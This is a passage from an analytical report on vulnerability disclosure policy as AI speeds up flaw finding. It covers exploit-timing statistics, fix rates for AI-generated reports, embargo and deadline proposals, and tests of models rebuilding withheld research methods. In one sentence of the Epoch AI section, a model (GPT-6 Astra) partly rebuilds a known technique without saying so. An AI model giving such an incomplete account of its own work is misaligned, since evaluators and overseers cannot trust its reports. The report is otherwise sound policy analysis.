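| Median time from CVE record to first public exploit code | Flaws for which somebody published exploit code | 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025, 5 days in 2026 |
| Mean time from patch to first observed attack | Attacked flaws known to Mandiant and Google | 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 5 days in 2023, an estimated −7 days in 2025 |

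Mandiant's number gets the most attention. In *M-Trends 2026* (2026), Mandiant interprets it to mean that exploitation routinely happens before a patch exists. Madhavapeddy cites the number to argue that embargoes no longer protect users. But a negative mean does not show that most attacks come before the patch, or that attackers have become faster at working from published information.

A few extreme values can move a mean a long way. Suppose attackers exploit 96 flaws five days after the patch and four flaws 312 days before it, the average length of the secret attacks that Bilge and Dumitras found. The mean is then

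(96 × 5 − 4 × 312) / 100 ≈ −7.7 days

The median is still five days. If the four secret attacks had gone unnoticed, the mean would also have been five days. A few zero-days could therefore lower the mean from 5 days to −7, even if the other attackers were no faster. Mandiant's actual mix of flaws is surely different, but the same arithmetic applies. CISA's median is much less sensitive to such cases because it depends on how many flaws fall on each side of the middle, not how far they are from it.

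A negative value is also poor evidence about reconstruction, because someone who attacks before the patch comes out normally cannot have learned of the flaw from the patch or from an advisory published with it. The attacker usually must have found the flaw independently or learned of it through a leak. The main exception is software, such as Firefox, whose fixes appear in public source code before users can install them. An attacker could reconstruct the flaw from the public fix and attack before the official patch comes out. Mandiant connects the negative figure with growing use of zero-days, particularly by espionage groups that target network equipment.

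The metric also measures only the time to the first attack. In 2025, at least two groups of attackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before there was a patch, and three more did so afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The earliest group made the flaw's time to exploit negative. Withholding details could have delayed only the later groups, whose timing does not affect the figure.

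Most of the decline in Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit came too early for AI to explain it. The mean fell by 58 days between 2018–19 and 2023, and another 12 days by 2025. Lbath and colleagues point out that AI systems were not yet finding flaws in real software in 2023. The sample also affects the mean, because Mandiant bases the report's metrics on its own investigations of targeted attacks, and skilled groups that choose their victims are the attackers most likely to have zero-days.

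VulnCheck has found no increase in the share of exploited flaws that attackers were already using by the day of disclosure. In CISA's catalogue, the share of sampled flaws listed on or before the day of their CVE record stayed between 24 and 30 percent every year, with no trend. These shares are a better guide than Mandiant's mean to how often attackers act before disclosure, because a single very long secret attack cannot distort them. In about a quarter of cases, therefore, withholding the details could not have stopped the earliest attacker.

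The figures for public exploit code need the most caution. The code appeared later in 2026 than before, the opposite of what we would expect if reconstruction had become faster. But attackers have no reason to publish what they build. Public databases gave an exploit release date for only four of the 18 flaws that Bilge and Dumitras studied. All four dates were within a day of disclosure, although attackers had already been using the flaws for months.

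Madhavapeddy's individual examples are better evidence of reconstruction than the −7. Someone tried to attack a flaw in marimo, a tool for writing Python programs, nine hours after the advisory, when no proof of concept was public. For Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, it took 20 hours. Fast attacks also happened before AI, so these two from 2026 do not show that such attacks have become more common. In 2004, the Witty worm appeared less than 48 hours after the disclosure of the flaw it exploited, although the timing led people to suspect that the attacker had prepared it earlier.

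### Why recorded attacks have not sped up

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the unchanged record but say the data cannot distinguish between them. Defenders may have dealt with more findings, and more severe ones, at the same pace. Or attackers may not yet be using AI at scale, or may be using it in ways the catalogues do not capture.

The first explanation accounts for repair times better than it does attack times. Vendors issued many more records for their own software while meeting the same deadlines, so some kept up. But good defence would not delay the first attack by much, because an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. If capable attackers were turning patches into exploits within hours, first attacks should come sooner even if most users patched quickly.

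Some direct evidence suggests that attackers have been slow to adopt AI. Lbath and colleagues found several confirmed incidents in which attackers used AI agents, including a campaign against hundreds of online retailers that cost about $25 per target. But they found no source attributing a measurable share of all break-ins to such agents. Attackers may also have little need for new exploits while so many old flaws remain unpatched. More than half of the antivirus signatures linked to the zero-days in Bilge and Dumitras's study were still detecting attacks when they wrote it, in some cases more than three years after disclosure.

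The series of CISA listings ends with CVE records published in mid-July 2026, because later records had not been public long enough to include. It therefore stops just before the August release of GLM 5.3, the first downloadable model comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits. The series shows that earlier AI systems did not visibly speed up attacks, but it cannot show what happened after attackers gained access to the models that performed well in laboratory tests.

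Even a large change in attackers' speed might be hard to see in CISA's data. The median time from a flaw's record to its CISA listing was already between two and five days in 2022, so it had little room to fall. It would reach zero only if the share of flaws listed by the day of the record rose from about a quarter to half. CISA also needs time to confirm an attack, and its listings give the date but not the time of day. If attackers cut their preparation from three days to three hours, much of the difference might not show in the listing dates.

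Because the median is already short, faster attacks could also do only limited extra harm, at least for the flaws that attackers already favour. With the 27-day patching half-life assumed for Larder, 95 percent of machines are still vulnerable after two days and 88 percent after five. Moving an attack from day five to day zero would therefore expose only 12 more machines in every hundred. The 14-day delay in the earlier illustration was already optimistic for a popular target.

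AI could do more harm by making it worthwhile to attack flaws that attackers would otherwise leave alone. In the honeypot study, 87 percent of the flaws attracted no recorded attacks, perhaps because building exploits for them was not worth the effort. If a model makes exploits easy to build, withholding details will no longer prevent attacks that it might otherwise have prevented for months. The median time to attack would not reveal this change, and could even rise as attackers worked through less attractive flaws, so the number of different flaws attacked each month would be a better measure.

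### Reports that nobody fixes

The third premise holds only if somebody uses the time to repair the flaw. How often this happens varies widely between programmes that report flaws. Lbath and colleagues compared how many of each programme's reports led to a fix.

| How the reports reach the code's owner | Programme | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the owner's normal workflow | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
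| As selected reports | Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 93% |
| | Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
| | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 58% |
| In bulk | syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| | Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
| | Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |
| | XBOW on HackerOne | 1,060 | 12% |

OSS-Fuzz, Project Zero and syzbot did not use language models for the reports counted here. Maintainers fixed only about a quarter of syzbot's reports, so AI did not create the problem of unanswered bulk reports, but it has made them much easier to produce. The four bulk programmes that do use AI had sent 8,265 reports, and 7,000 of these were still unfixed when Lbath and colleagues collected the figures.

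Not all of these are exploitable flaws. Some reports may be wrong or trivial, different programmes may have reported the same flaw, and maintainers had had little time to act on many of the latest reports. The programmes also examined different software, so the gap between 5 and 94 percent does not measure the effect of sending reports in bulk. Still, the low rates show that telling a maintainer about a flaw often does not lead to a prompt fix.

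This weakens the case for withholding details until a patch is released, since a patch may never come. If a finder keeps an unrepaired flaw secret, users remain exposed to anyone who rediscovers it, but if she publishes at the deadline, attackers learn of a flaw that users cannot patch. She can reduce the maintainer's work by sending a correct patch with the report. Maintainers merged 69 percent of the patches from one AI programme that Lbath and colleagues examined, though those patches may have been for the easier flaws.

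A finished patch does not always end the danger either. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7 percent of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. Developers who use the patched code then have to accept the new version. Lbath and colleagues cite another study in which projects accepted 65 percent of automated security updates to the outside code they relied on, and only 3 percent of the updates broke the software. Fear of breakage may therefore be a poor reason for many of the refusals.

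The largest losses seem to come at the last step, when organisations have to install the fix. Verizon's annual report on data breaches found that in 2025 organisations had fully repaired only 26 percent of the flaws attackers were known to be exploiting. That standard is strict, since a company that patched 99 of its 100 servers would not meet it, but an attacker may need only one unpatched server. These were also the flaws with the strongest public warnings.

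For a flaw that an organisation never finishes repairing, withholding the exploit postpones the attack without preventing it.

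## Proposed rules for disclosing software flaws

People who find software flaws can no longer count on attackers not knowing about them, on patches staying hard to read, or on maintainers finishing the repair. In response, maintainers, researchers and companies have made conflicting proposals, some to abandon secrecy and others to strengthen it. Each proposal depends on a particular assumption behind withholding details having failed, and could leave users worse off if that assumption still holds.

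### Handling AI-found flaws in public

The most radical proposal came from Jeremy Stanley (2026) in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted on 28 April to oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. He was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. He also worried that companies train their models on users' prompts, so a maintainer who asked a public chatbot to help with a secret fix might be passing the secret on to its other users.

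Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, and his reasons were mostly practical. He explained the next day that the flood of reports was causing accidental embargo breaks. Many of his developers also relied on language models and resisted working on secret fixes without them. If a project published each report on arrival, more of its community could help.

In May, Jacob Bachmeyer proposed a general rule that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a public model as already public. He cited Clemens Lang of Red Hat, a Linux distributor, whose cryptography team was receiving duplicate reports from independent groups during embargoes. If a criminal had already found the same flaw with the same tool, an embargo would not keep it from him. Bachmeyer added that embargoes can delay the patch.

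Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, similarly argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that maintainers owed researchers a prompt answer because researchers offered rare insight and kept it confidential. He thinks neither is worth much now that anyone can run a capable model. But he also thinks attackers probably have as much trouble as defenders telling a model's real findings from its false ones. If so, few attackers may have confirmed a given flaw, even if anyone could find it.

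Colleagues who favoured embargoes told Stanley that public models were slow and expensive. They argued that saying someone else could find a flaw with the same model was like saying anyone could find any flaw with enough time and money. They also estimated that new user data took about six months to reach a model. Greg Dahlman made a similar point about Openwall's 14-day cap on embargoes, so the worry about training data is the weakest part of Stanley's case.

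The argument from cost is weaker now than it was in April. By the autumn, Xint's system needed only 90 minutes to find four critical flaws in nginx. But cost still deters petty criminals more than well-funded groups, and a public report would help petty criminals most.

Another objection, sent from the sales address of a firm called ROI AI, was that public reports put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers. Bachmeyer suspected that he was debating a machine built to promote a product, but the objection is good whoever wrote it. Even if duplicate reports show that a few people have found a flaw, publishing the report reveals it to everyone.

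Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much faster a project can work in public. Suppose attackers have a constant chance each day of finding Larder's overrun, with an average wait of *m* days. If the embargo lasts *T* days, the average time during which an attacker has the flaw and users have no patch is

unprotected time = *T* − *m*(1 − e<sup>−*T*/*m*</sup>)

Larder's patch reached the public on day 47. If the maintainer had worked in public instead, and attackers had needed one day to build an attack from the report, users would have been unprotected from day 1 until the patch.

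| Average wait before an attacker finds the flaw | Unprotected time with a 47-day embargo | Public repair is better if it takes less than |
|---|---|---|
| 17 years (RAND's rate) | 0.2 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 days | 9.5 days | 10.5 days |
| 30 days | 23 days | 24 days |

If attackers find such flaws at RAND's rate, working in public would almost never reduce the risk. If they take a month on average, a maintainer who can halve the repair time by working in public slightly reduces the time attackers have to exploit the flaw. Even this comparison overstates the benefit of working in public, because a day on which everyone has the flaw is more dangerous than a day on which one attacker does.

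Bachmeyer's rule therefore fits flaws that several people have already reported and that a project can fix in days, but it fits poorly when the repair is hard or distributors need time to package it. Stanley himself settled on the milder course of continuing to remind colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful with shared models while working on secret fixes.

### Shortening the deadline

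Himanshu Anand, the analyst who built a React exploit in 30 minutes, wants researchers to keep reporting flaws privately but give vendors far less time to fix them. He had reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop buy expensive items for nothing and learned that ten other researchers had reported it within six weeks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI*, Anand concluded that the 90-day window protects nobody. He thinks monthly patch cycles are equally out of date and that vendors should drop other work to fix every critical flaw immediately.

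In his case, the flaw was rediscovered quickly, but the shop was also slow to fix it and still had the flaw after ten reports. A quick fix was unusually easy because the shop ran its own website and didn't have to wait for customers to install an update. Larder's maintainer controls only the first of many steps needed to get a fix installed.

Google and Anthropic have adopted shorter deadlines, though less drastic ones than Anand wants. Under the policy Silvanovich announced on 13 November 2026, Project Zero publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, and no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

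Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. The change applies to flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. The company's stated reasons are that its staff are seeing more rediscovery as models improve and that models can now help write the fixes.

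OpenAI's outbound disclosure policy, published in June 2025, left timelines open-ended by default. This gives maintainers time for difficult repairs, but it removes the pressure that a fixed date puts on a slow vendor.

The results of applying the rules to Larder depend heavily on when the patch arrives. The table assumes that the patch still comes out on day 47 and that users patch half of the unpatched machines every 27 days.

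| Rule | Details become public | Machines patched by then |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero until November 2026 | Day 77 | 54% |
| Project Zero now | Day 90 | 67% |
| Project Zero from February 2027 | Day 60 | 28% |
| Project Zero from January 2028 | Day 30 | None |
| Anthropic from January 2027, serious flaw | Day 30, or day 44 with an extension | None |

Project Zero's current rule keeps Larder's details secret 13 days longer than the old one, because the old rule restarted its countdown when the patch came out. From 2028, the details would be public 17 days before the patch. The deadlines are supposed to prevent this by making the vendor work faster, but Larder's volunteer may not be able to.

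If he did finish by day 25, Project Zero would publish five days later, when about 12 percent of machines had the patch. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a general wait of 30 days after a patch before the company publishes full technical details, by which time 54 percent of machines would have the patch. Silvanovich thinks such a wait is meaningless because the patch reveals the details, and that it gives users a false sense of secrecy.

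The 30-day wait still has some value for flaws that models cannot exploit, such as 10 of the 18 in the Firefox test, but the share of such flaws will probably shrink as models improve. The wait also delays security staff who want a test for the flaw. For both reasons, the case for the wait is weaker than it was and may soon disappear.

The companies also disagree about whether deadlines should depend on severity. Project Zero ignores it because a flaw's severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find it. Silvanovich is right about that, but severity does affect how much harm follows, and a maintainer with ten reports and time for three needs some way to choose. Anthropic's two deadlines at least put the dangerous flaws first.

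When Project Zero consulted vendors, they raised a related worry that they might rush to fix bugs with a deadline before more severe bugs without one. They also warned that some companies would stop trying if the deadline was clearly unachievable, and that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. Project Zero is phasing in its deadlines for these reasons.

Anthropic's record shows how hard it is to enforce a deadline on reports sent in bulk. As of 2 November, its dashboard listed 5,087 reported flaws, of which 629, or about 12 percent, had been patched (Anthropic, 2026). A few weeks after the dashboard launched, VulnCheck found ten flaws that Anthropic had not published even though the 90-day deadline had passed. In November, the company acknowledged that it was still holding overdue reports of serious flaws and gave the maintainers 30 more days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic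 vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, observed that these flaws had already passed the 90-day deadline, which was three times as long as the new one.

A deadline puts little pressure on anyone if the finder does not enforce it. But if Anthropic had strictly enforced its deadline on thousands of unpatched flaws, it would have given attackers a list of flaws to exploit. The new policy allows some flexibility to avoid this. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic will negotiate a timeline for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet standards. The deadlines do not apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed. Anthropic also tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending many reports, which may matter more to a volunteer than the length of the deadline.

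### Keeping embargoes and making them more reliable

Red Hat wants to keep coordinated disclosure. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Emily Fox (2026) wrote for the company that AI's speed cannot override the need for a process driven by people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del "Vulnpocalypse"* (2026) makes the argument at more length, saying that after a flaw is found, experts still have to confirm it, judge its impact, write a dependable fix and tell operators how to protect themselves. On this view, defenders use the time that secrecy gives them and would suffer without it.

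Copy Fail, the Linux flaw that Xint published in April 2026, gives some support for this. Red Hat issued its first advisory with a fix five days later, and by 12 May customers had opened 1,132 support cases about the flaw. Some of these customers depend on old applications that tend to break when the operating system changes, so they needed tested packages and advice as well as a few lines of repaired code. Advance notice would have let Red Hat prepare the packages and advice.

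Red Hat has a commercial interest in early access because it sells a Linux distribution and support for it. But Red Hat's *The hidden costs of embargoes* (2015) criticized embargoes for shutting out most of the community and called for a more open security process. Stanley's overwhelmed coordinators were still describing much the same problem 11 years later.

Even people who value embargoes doubt they can hold in large groups. Moussouris writes that coordination becomes vastly more complex with each added party, and expects many more cases like PHP2Shell as people use AI to audit the same basic software. Google Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties, having seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

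The hacker and security writer Space Rogue blames broken embargoes on the participants. In November 2026, his employer, Semgrep, was preparing protections for a serious flaw under embargo when another company published a blog post on it about six hours early, before the vendor's patch. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (2026), Space Rogue attributes such behaviour to competition for attention and says companies that publish early should expect researchers to stop inviting them to join embargoes.

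He has supported full disclosure for decades as a way to pressure vendors that refuse to act. He also accepts that evidence of active attacks can justify breaking an embargo. But he says a company that dislikes the terms should negotiate others or refuse them: "If you don't agree with an embargo, don't accept it."

Exclusion would deter companies that publish early for publicity. It would do less in a dispute like Chainguard's, where the company believed attacks had begun. It would also leave the excluded company's users without a patch on release day, although they did nothing wrong. It would not have stopped the forum user who posted the PHP identifiers.

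Inviting fewer vendors is easier than making each one more reliable. For the 100 vendors assumed earlier, inviting only ten would reduce the risk of a leak from 63 percent to just under 10 percent, as would making all 100 ten times as reliable. The other 90 would get the patch when the public did, so a coordinator should choose the ten whose updates reach the most people. But if attackers can find the flaw on their own, even preventing every leak wouldn't delay them much.

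### Getting the patch to users first

Publishing sooner and keeping better secrets both leave a gap between the first public clue and the installed patch. Madhavapeddy, the cohttp maintainer, wants to shorten that gap, and InfoQ summarises his conclusion as a need for faster patching and releases. If the second premise has failed, as he believes, maintainers also have reason to give few clues until users can install the patch.

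An open project such as Firefox can prepare a security fix in a private copy of its code and publish it on the day of the release. Attackers then lose the time they would otherwise have between the public fix and the update, a median of 19 days in the Anthropic tests. More frequent releases also shorten this gap, without hiding anything.

Fewer people review a fix that is prepared privately, though, so it is more likely to be incomplete. The project also has to keep the private copy from leaking. For a small team with a simple fix, releasing it the same day may be easier than keeping it secret for a week.

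The finder can speed up the repair by sending a patch with the report. In the oss-security thread, Lucas Holt asked anyone who publishes an AI finding to have the model write a possible patch too, rather than leave the work to a volunteer. Anthropic includes a patch where it can. For Firefox, it sent the first bug report with a patch that Claude had written and its staff had checked. By the time Anthropic had submitted that report, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser, and Mozilla asked for everything in bulk.

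Few maintainers could accept that. Mozilla employs people to sort such reports and, according to Tom's Hardware, published 423 security fixes in April 2026. But a volunteer who receives fifty patches has to check all fifty, and a patch that only hides the symptom may lead them to close a report they should have kept open.

Automatic updates help more than any of these measures, because the last step is usually the slowest. But they remove the chance to test a patch first, and Red Hat's customers with fragile applications need to do that. Vendors can sometimes protect people before a patch is ready by turning off the vulnerable feature. Silvanovich recommends planning for this, since defenders will not always be the first to find a flaw.

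### Announcing that a flaw exists

Project Zero's early notices name the vendor and the product before a patch is released, which looks like a mistake if it is best to reveal little before then. Willis introduced the notices so that companies using somebody else's code would know a fix was coming, and did not expect them to help attackers. The team makes the same assumption in its FAQ, which says that knowing a flaw has been reported in Android's media server is not useful because all complex software has flaws.

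That was a reasonable view when finding the flaw took an expert weeks. If Chainguard's account of its overnight discovery in PHP is right, a product's name can now be enough to direct a search.

How much a notice helps attackers depends on what they would have searched anyway. Suppose an attacker believes that a major browser has a 90 percent chance of containing a serious flaw his model can find, and that an obscure chip driver has a 2 percent chance. If he trusts that his model can find whatever Project Zero found, a notice about either product raises its figure to nearly 100 percent. That is a small increase for the browser but a nearly fiftyfold increase for the driver.

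But the notices are also most useful to defenders in cases like the driver. Willis wrote that the team had been concentrating on chips and their drivers, where fixes take especially long to pass from one company to the next. A phone maker can learn from a notice that it should ask its chip supplier about a fix. A private message could serve the same purpose, if Project Zero or the supplier knew whom to send it to.

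The notices would also do little harm if attackers could afford to search everything. Silvanovich argues for short deadlines on the assumption that attackers are getting close to that point, so her policy and the notices are not strictly contradictory. The danger is greatest now, while a thorough search is effective but still expensive enough that attackers have to choose their targets.

Anthropic discloses much less. For each flaw, its public ledger lists a hash, a short code computed from the flaw's details. Anyone who later receives the details can recompute the code to confirm that they match, but working out the flaw from the code is impractical. Anthropic adds a severity rating after it contacts the maintainer, and names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends.

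The ledger had 7,349 entries in early November. It lets outsiders hold Anthropic to its deadlines, as VulnCheck did, without telling attackers where to look. It doesn't help the phone maker, which cannot tell which entries concern its suppliers. Project Zero could combine the two approaches by publishing hashes for obscure components and naming only products that attackers already search heavily for flaws.

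### What the law requires

Company policies are voluntary, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes legal duties on manufacturers that sell products containing software there. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

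The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public. An unpatched flaw could still leak from any agency that learns of it, so the national team may delay passing a report to other countries, for example while coordinated disclosure is under way. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

The duties apply only once someone has exploited a flaw, so they do not settle how long a finder should wait before disclosing a flaw that nobody has exploited. They also do not bind Larder's volunteer, who sells nothing, though they do bind the phone maker that uses his code. From December 2027, the phone maker will also have to tell him about any flaw it finds in Larder and share any fix it has written. Manufacturers will have to publish information about the flaws they fix, but in justified cases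 they may wait until users have had a chance to patch.

American states have concentrated on the companies that build AI models. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten bills in seven states, four of which had become law by August. None of the bills regulates security researchers or protects those who use AI for authorised work. Disclose.io infers that AI developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will be quicker to refuse ambiguous requests. If that happens, maintainers will lose some of the help they need to meet shorter deadlines, while attackers can turn to open-weight models.

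### Which rule suits which flaw

A vendor with automatic updates can accept the strictest deadline, because it controls both the fix and its delivery. If half of the remaining machines update each day, fewer than 1 percent are still vulnerable after a week. A finder can then publish a proof of concept with little risk, and has no reason to name the product beforehand.

Larder is harder because the maintainer needs help from distributors, and any of them could leak the details. A short embargo among a few distributors is worth keeping while nobody else seems to have found the flaw. Once duplicate reports arrive, the embargo's expected benefit falls, and the maintainer should release the patch as soon as it works, even if some distributors' packages aren't ready.

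If a device will never get a patch, giving the vendor time before disclosure only delays the warning to owners. They need to know which product is affected so that they can disconnect it, block outside access or replace it. The warning also helps attackers, but owners who don't receive it will keep using the device. These reasons don't justify publishing the exploit, which petty criminals could use but would not help most owners.

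The periods in the table are judgements based on these arguments, not measured optimums.

| Case | Before a fix or workaround | Timing | Technical details |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor with automatic updates | Tell only the vendor | Deadline of about 30 days, or seven if attacks have begun | Publish about a week after the patch, once nearly all machines have updated |
| Open-source library with many distributors | Send the maintainer a proposed patch, and do not name the library in public | Embargo of a few days among the largest distributors, ending early if others report the flaw | Release a safe test for the flaw with the patch, and hold the exploit for up to 30 days |
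| Device that is never patched | Ask the vendor or a coordinator to find a workaround and contact known owners | Warn the public as soon as there is a usable workaround, or at once if attacks have begun | Publish the product and the protective steps, and withhold the exploit while many devices remain in use |

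## Rebuilding a research method that was left out of a paper

Researchers can also publish a result and hold back the method behind it. This protects little if models can rebuild research methods as readily as Mythos Preview rebuilt attacks from Firefox patches. Several studies have tested whether they can, using harmless methods and giving models part of a paper or only the problem it solved. The models have generally done much worse than they do with software. But one of them worked out in less than half an hour how the US National Security Agency (NSA) had produced a set of unexplained numbers in the 1990s.

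### What a paper reveals without its method

In *FrontierScience Bench*, Li, Torres-Garcia and colleagues (2025) removed the methods and results from 88 AI papers and asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write the missing methods. A panel of models scored each attempt from 1 to 10 for how closely it matched the original. All four models averaged between 3 and 3.5. Their attempts included some correct basic steps but lacked the specific details a working method needs.

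The scores may understate what the models could do, because a different method that worked just as well would have scored badly, and nobody ran the proposed experiments. The scores are also imprecise. Li and colleagues compared the panel's scores with one person's on ten attempts. On the five attempts that the person rated 4, the rating closest to the models' averages, the panel's scores differed from the person's by an average of one point.

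Removing the methods cleanly was hard. Introductions and discussions of related work also contained clues, so people had to go through every paper by hand, twice. Three attempts to automate the job failed. An author who deletes only the methods section may leave much of the method in the paper.

Even a paper's reference list can reveal its idea. *Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 643 papers in six fields, from machine learning to medicine. The models saw only the titles and abstracts of the earlier works that each paper cited. Each model proposed five guesses at the paper's idea, and other models judged whether each guess matched the real one.

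Between 3.4 and 15.0 percent of proposals matched, depending on the model and the field. Chen and colleagues then combined the four best models. Each made five proposals, the models reviewed one another's work, and a tournament picked five of the 20. Between 22.9 and 41.6 percent of these matched, depending on the field.

These figures are shares of proposals, and the shares of papers are quite different. At least one of the five proposals matched for 55.1 percent of papers with the best single model in each field, and for 57.1 percent with the combined system. The combined system's extra matches were mostly on papers where a single model would have had a match anyway.

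Which figure matters depends on how many proposals someone has the resources to test. Someone who tests all five will have the right one for just over half of the papers, whichever system they use. Someone who tests only one, picked at random, will be right about 15 percent of the time with a single model and 36 percent with the combined system.

The combined system still matched 31.1 percent of the time on 236 papers that appeared after the latest estimated end of any model's training data, so the models were not just remembering the papers. But Chen and colleagues have not compared the judging models' decisions with people's, and some of those models were much more lenient than others. A match also means only that a summary of 50 to 100 words resembles the paper's abstract, and most of the work of building a method comes after that.

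### From an idea to a working method

Lin and Sie (2026), in *Quantifying the Reproducibility of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models*, measured how much each part of a paper helps a model reconstruct its method. They used a paper by Lin's team that was still unpublished, so no model could have memorised it. It describes how to use a few brightness measurements to estimate the full spectrum of an icy body beyond Neptune, which is how much light the body reflects at each wavelength.

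Two small open-weight models each made 200 attempts to describe the method from the title, another 200 from the title and abstract, and another 200 with the methods section added. Lin and Sie sorted the attempts into 15 groups by the technical terms they contained, and calculated the entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*k*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*k*</sub>

Here *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of attempts in group *k*. Entropy is easier to picture as 2<sup>*H*</sup>, the number of equally common approaches that would give the same entropy. The table also gives the distance between the attempts and the real method, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

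| What the model received | Approaches, DeepSeek | Approaches, GPT-oss | Distance, DeepSeek | Distance, GPT-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 12.6 | 11.6 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Title and abstract | 8.2 | 11.5 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Title, abstract and methods | 6.1 | 8.3 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

Giving DeepSeek the abstract brought its attempts closer to the real method, and adding the methods section then brought a smaller improvement. For GPT-oss, the methods section helped more. Neither model settled on a single approach even with the full description, though some of the remaining variation comes from attempts that describe the same approach in different words.

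Three stronger models then wrote code, which Lin and Sie ran on real observations. Given only the title, all three chose generic statistical techniques, and the results were physically meaningless. Given the abstract, all three correctly began by describing each spectrum as a mixture of a few basic shapes, but their code could produce impossible spectra, such as ones with negative light. Given the methods section, they wrote code that worked, but its margins of error were too narrow.

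The margins were wrong because all three models had treated the errors in different parts of the spectrum as unrelated. Lin's team had corrected for this with a statistical tool called a Gaussian copula, which they did not mention in the draft but added to the paper before publication. Researchers who want to withhold a method could run the same test on their drafts, since leaving out a step does not protect it if every model can fill it in.

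This is a single paper, and Lin and Sie chose it partly because so many techniques could plausibly solve the problem. The models also got no feedback on how their code performed on real observations. An agent that could compare its margins of error with known spectra might have found they were too narrow and looked for the reason.

In a harder experiment by the research group Epoch AI, the models failed even though they could test and revise their work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor), worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique by human researchers in which a model learns from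 its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. It also slowed training, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

The models discussed so far had to reinvent SDPO because they had no description of it. In other tests by Epoch AI, the SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, and Fable 5 was given the text of the paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning that it had done so. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. None of the three matched the original result.

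If a model working alone can't reproduce SDPO when given the paper, withholding the paper would delay that model very little. It could still delay skilled people, who can get more out of a paper than these models did.

### The NSA's unexplained numbers

ECDSA, a digital signature standard that helps secure much of the web, relies on equations called elliptic curves. When the American standards agency NIST published a set of recommended curves in 2000, it also published the seeds, which are the numbers used to generate part of each curve. The NSA had supplied the seeds and never said how it chose them.

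Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) describes the favourite theory of where the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from, which was based on the recollections of Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee. He remembered hashing a joke sentence saying that he and a colleague deserved a raise. Amateurs investigated, and Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the answer. Three years later, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke. Claude found the answer in under 30 minutes, according to Faridi's *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026).

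The NSA had used an ordinary random number generator, not a joke, and started it from the time on a computer's clock in 1997 or 1998. The agency took 20 bytes at a time and threw away any that did not give a valid curve. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by writing his own version of the program.

His check was almost conclusive, because a 20-byte seed has 2<sup>160</sup> possible values and a wrong procedure has practically no chance of producing the published one. The search is also quick once somebody has thought of the clock. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so a program that tried a million starting times a second would finish in about a minute.

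The recovered procedure gives roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for why the NSA kept some and skipped others. Anthropic chose to publish this success, but nobody outside the company can tell how many similar puzzles its models have failed to solve.

### Why some methods are easier to rebuild

The NSA's seeds and SDPO are close to opposite extremes, and an attack on Larder falls much nearer to the seeds.

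| Method | How to test a guess | What is left to guess | Unwritten skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's seeds | Compare the output with a published number, almost instantly | The type of procedure, then about 63 million starting times | Very little |
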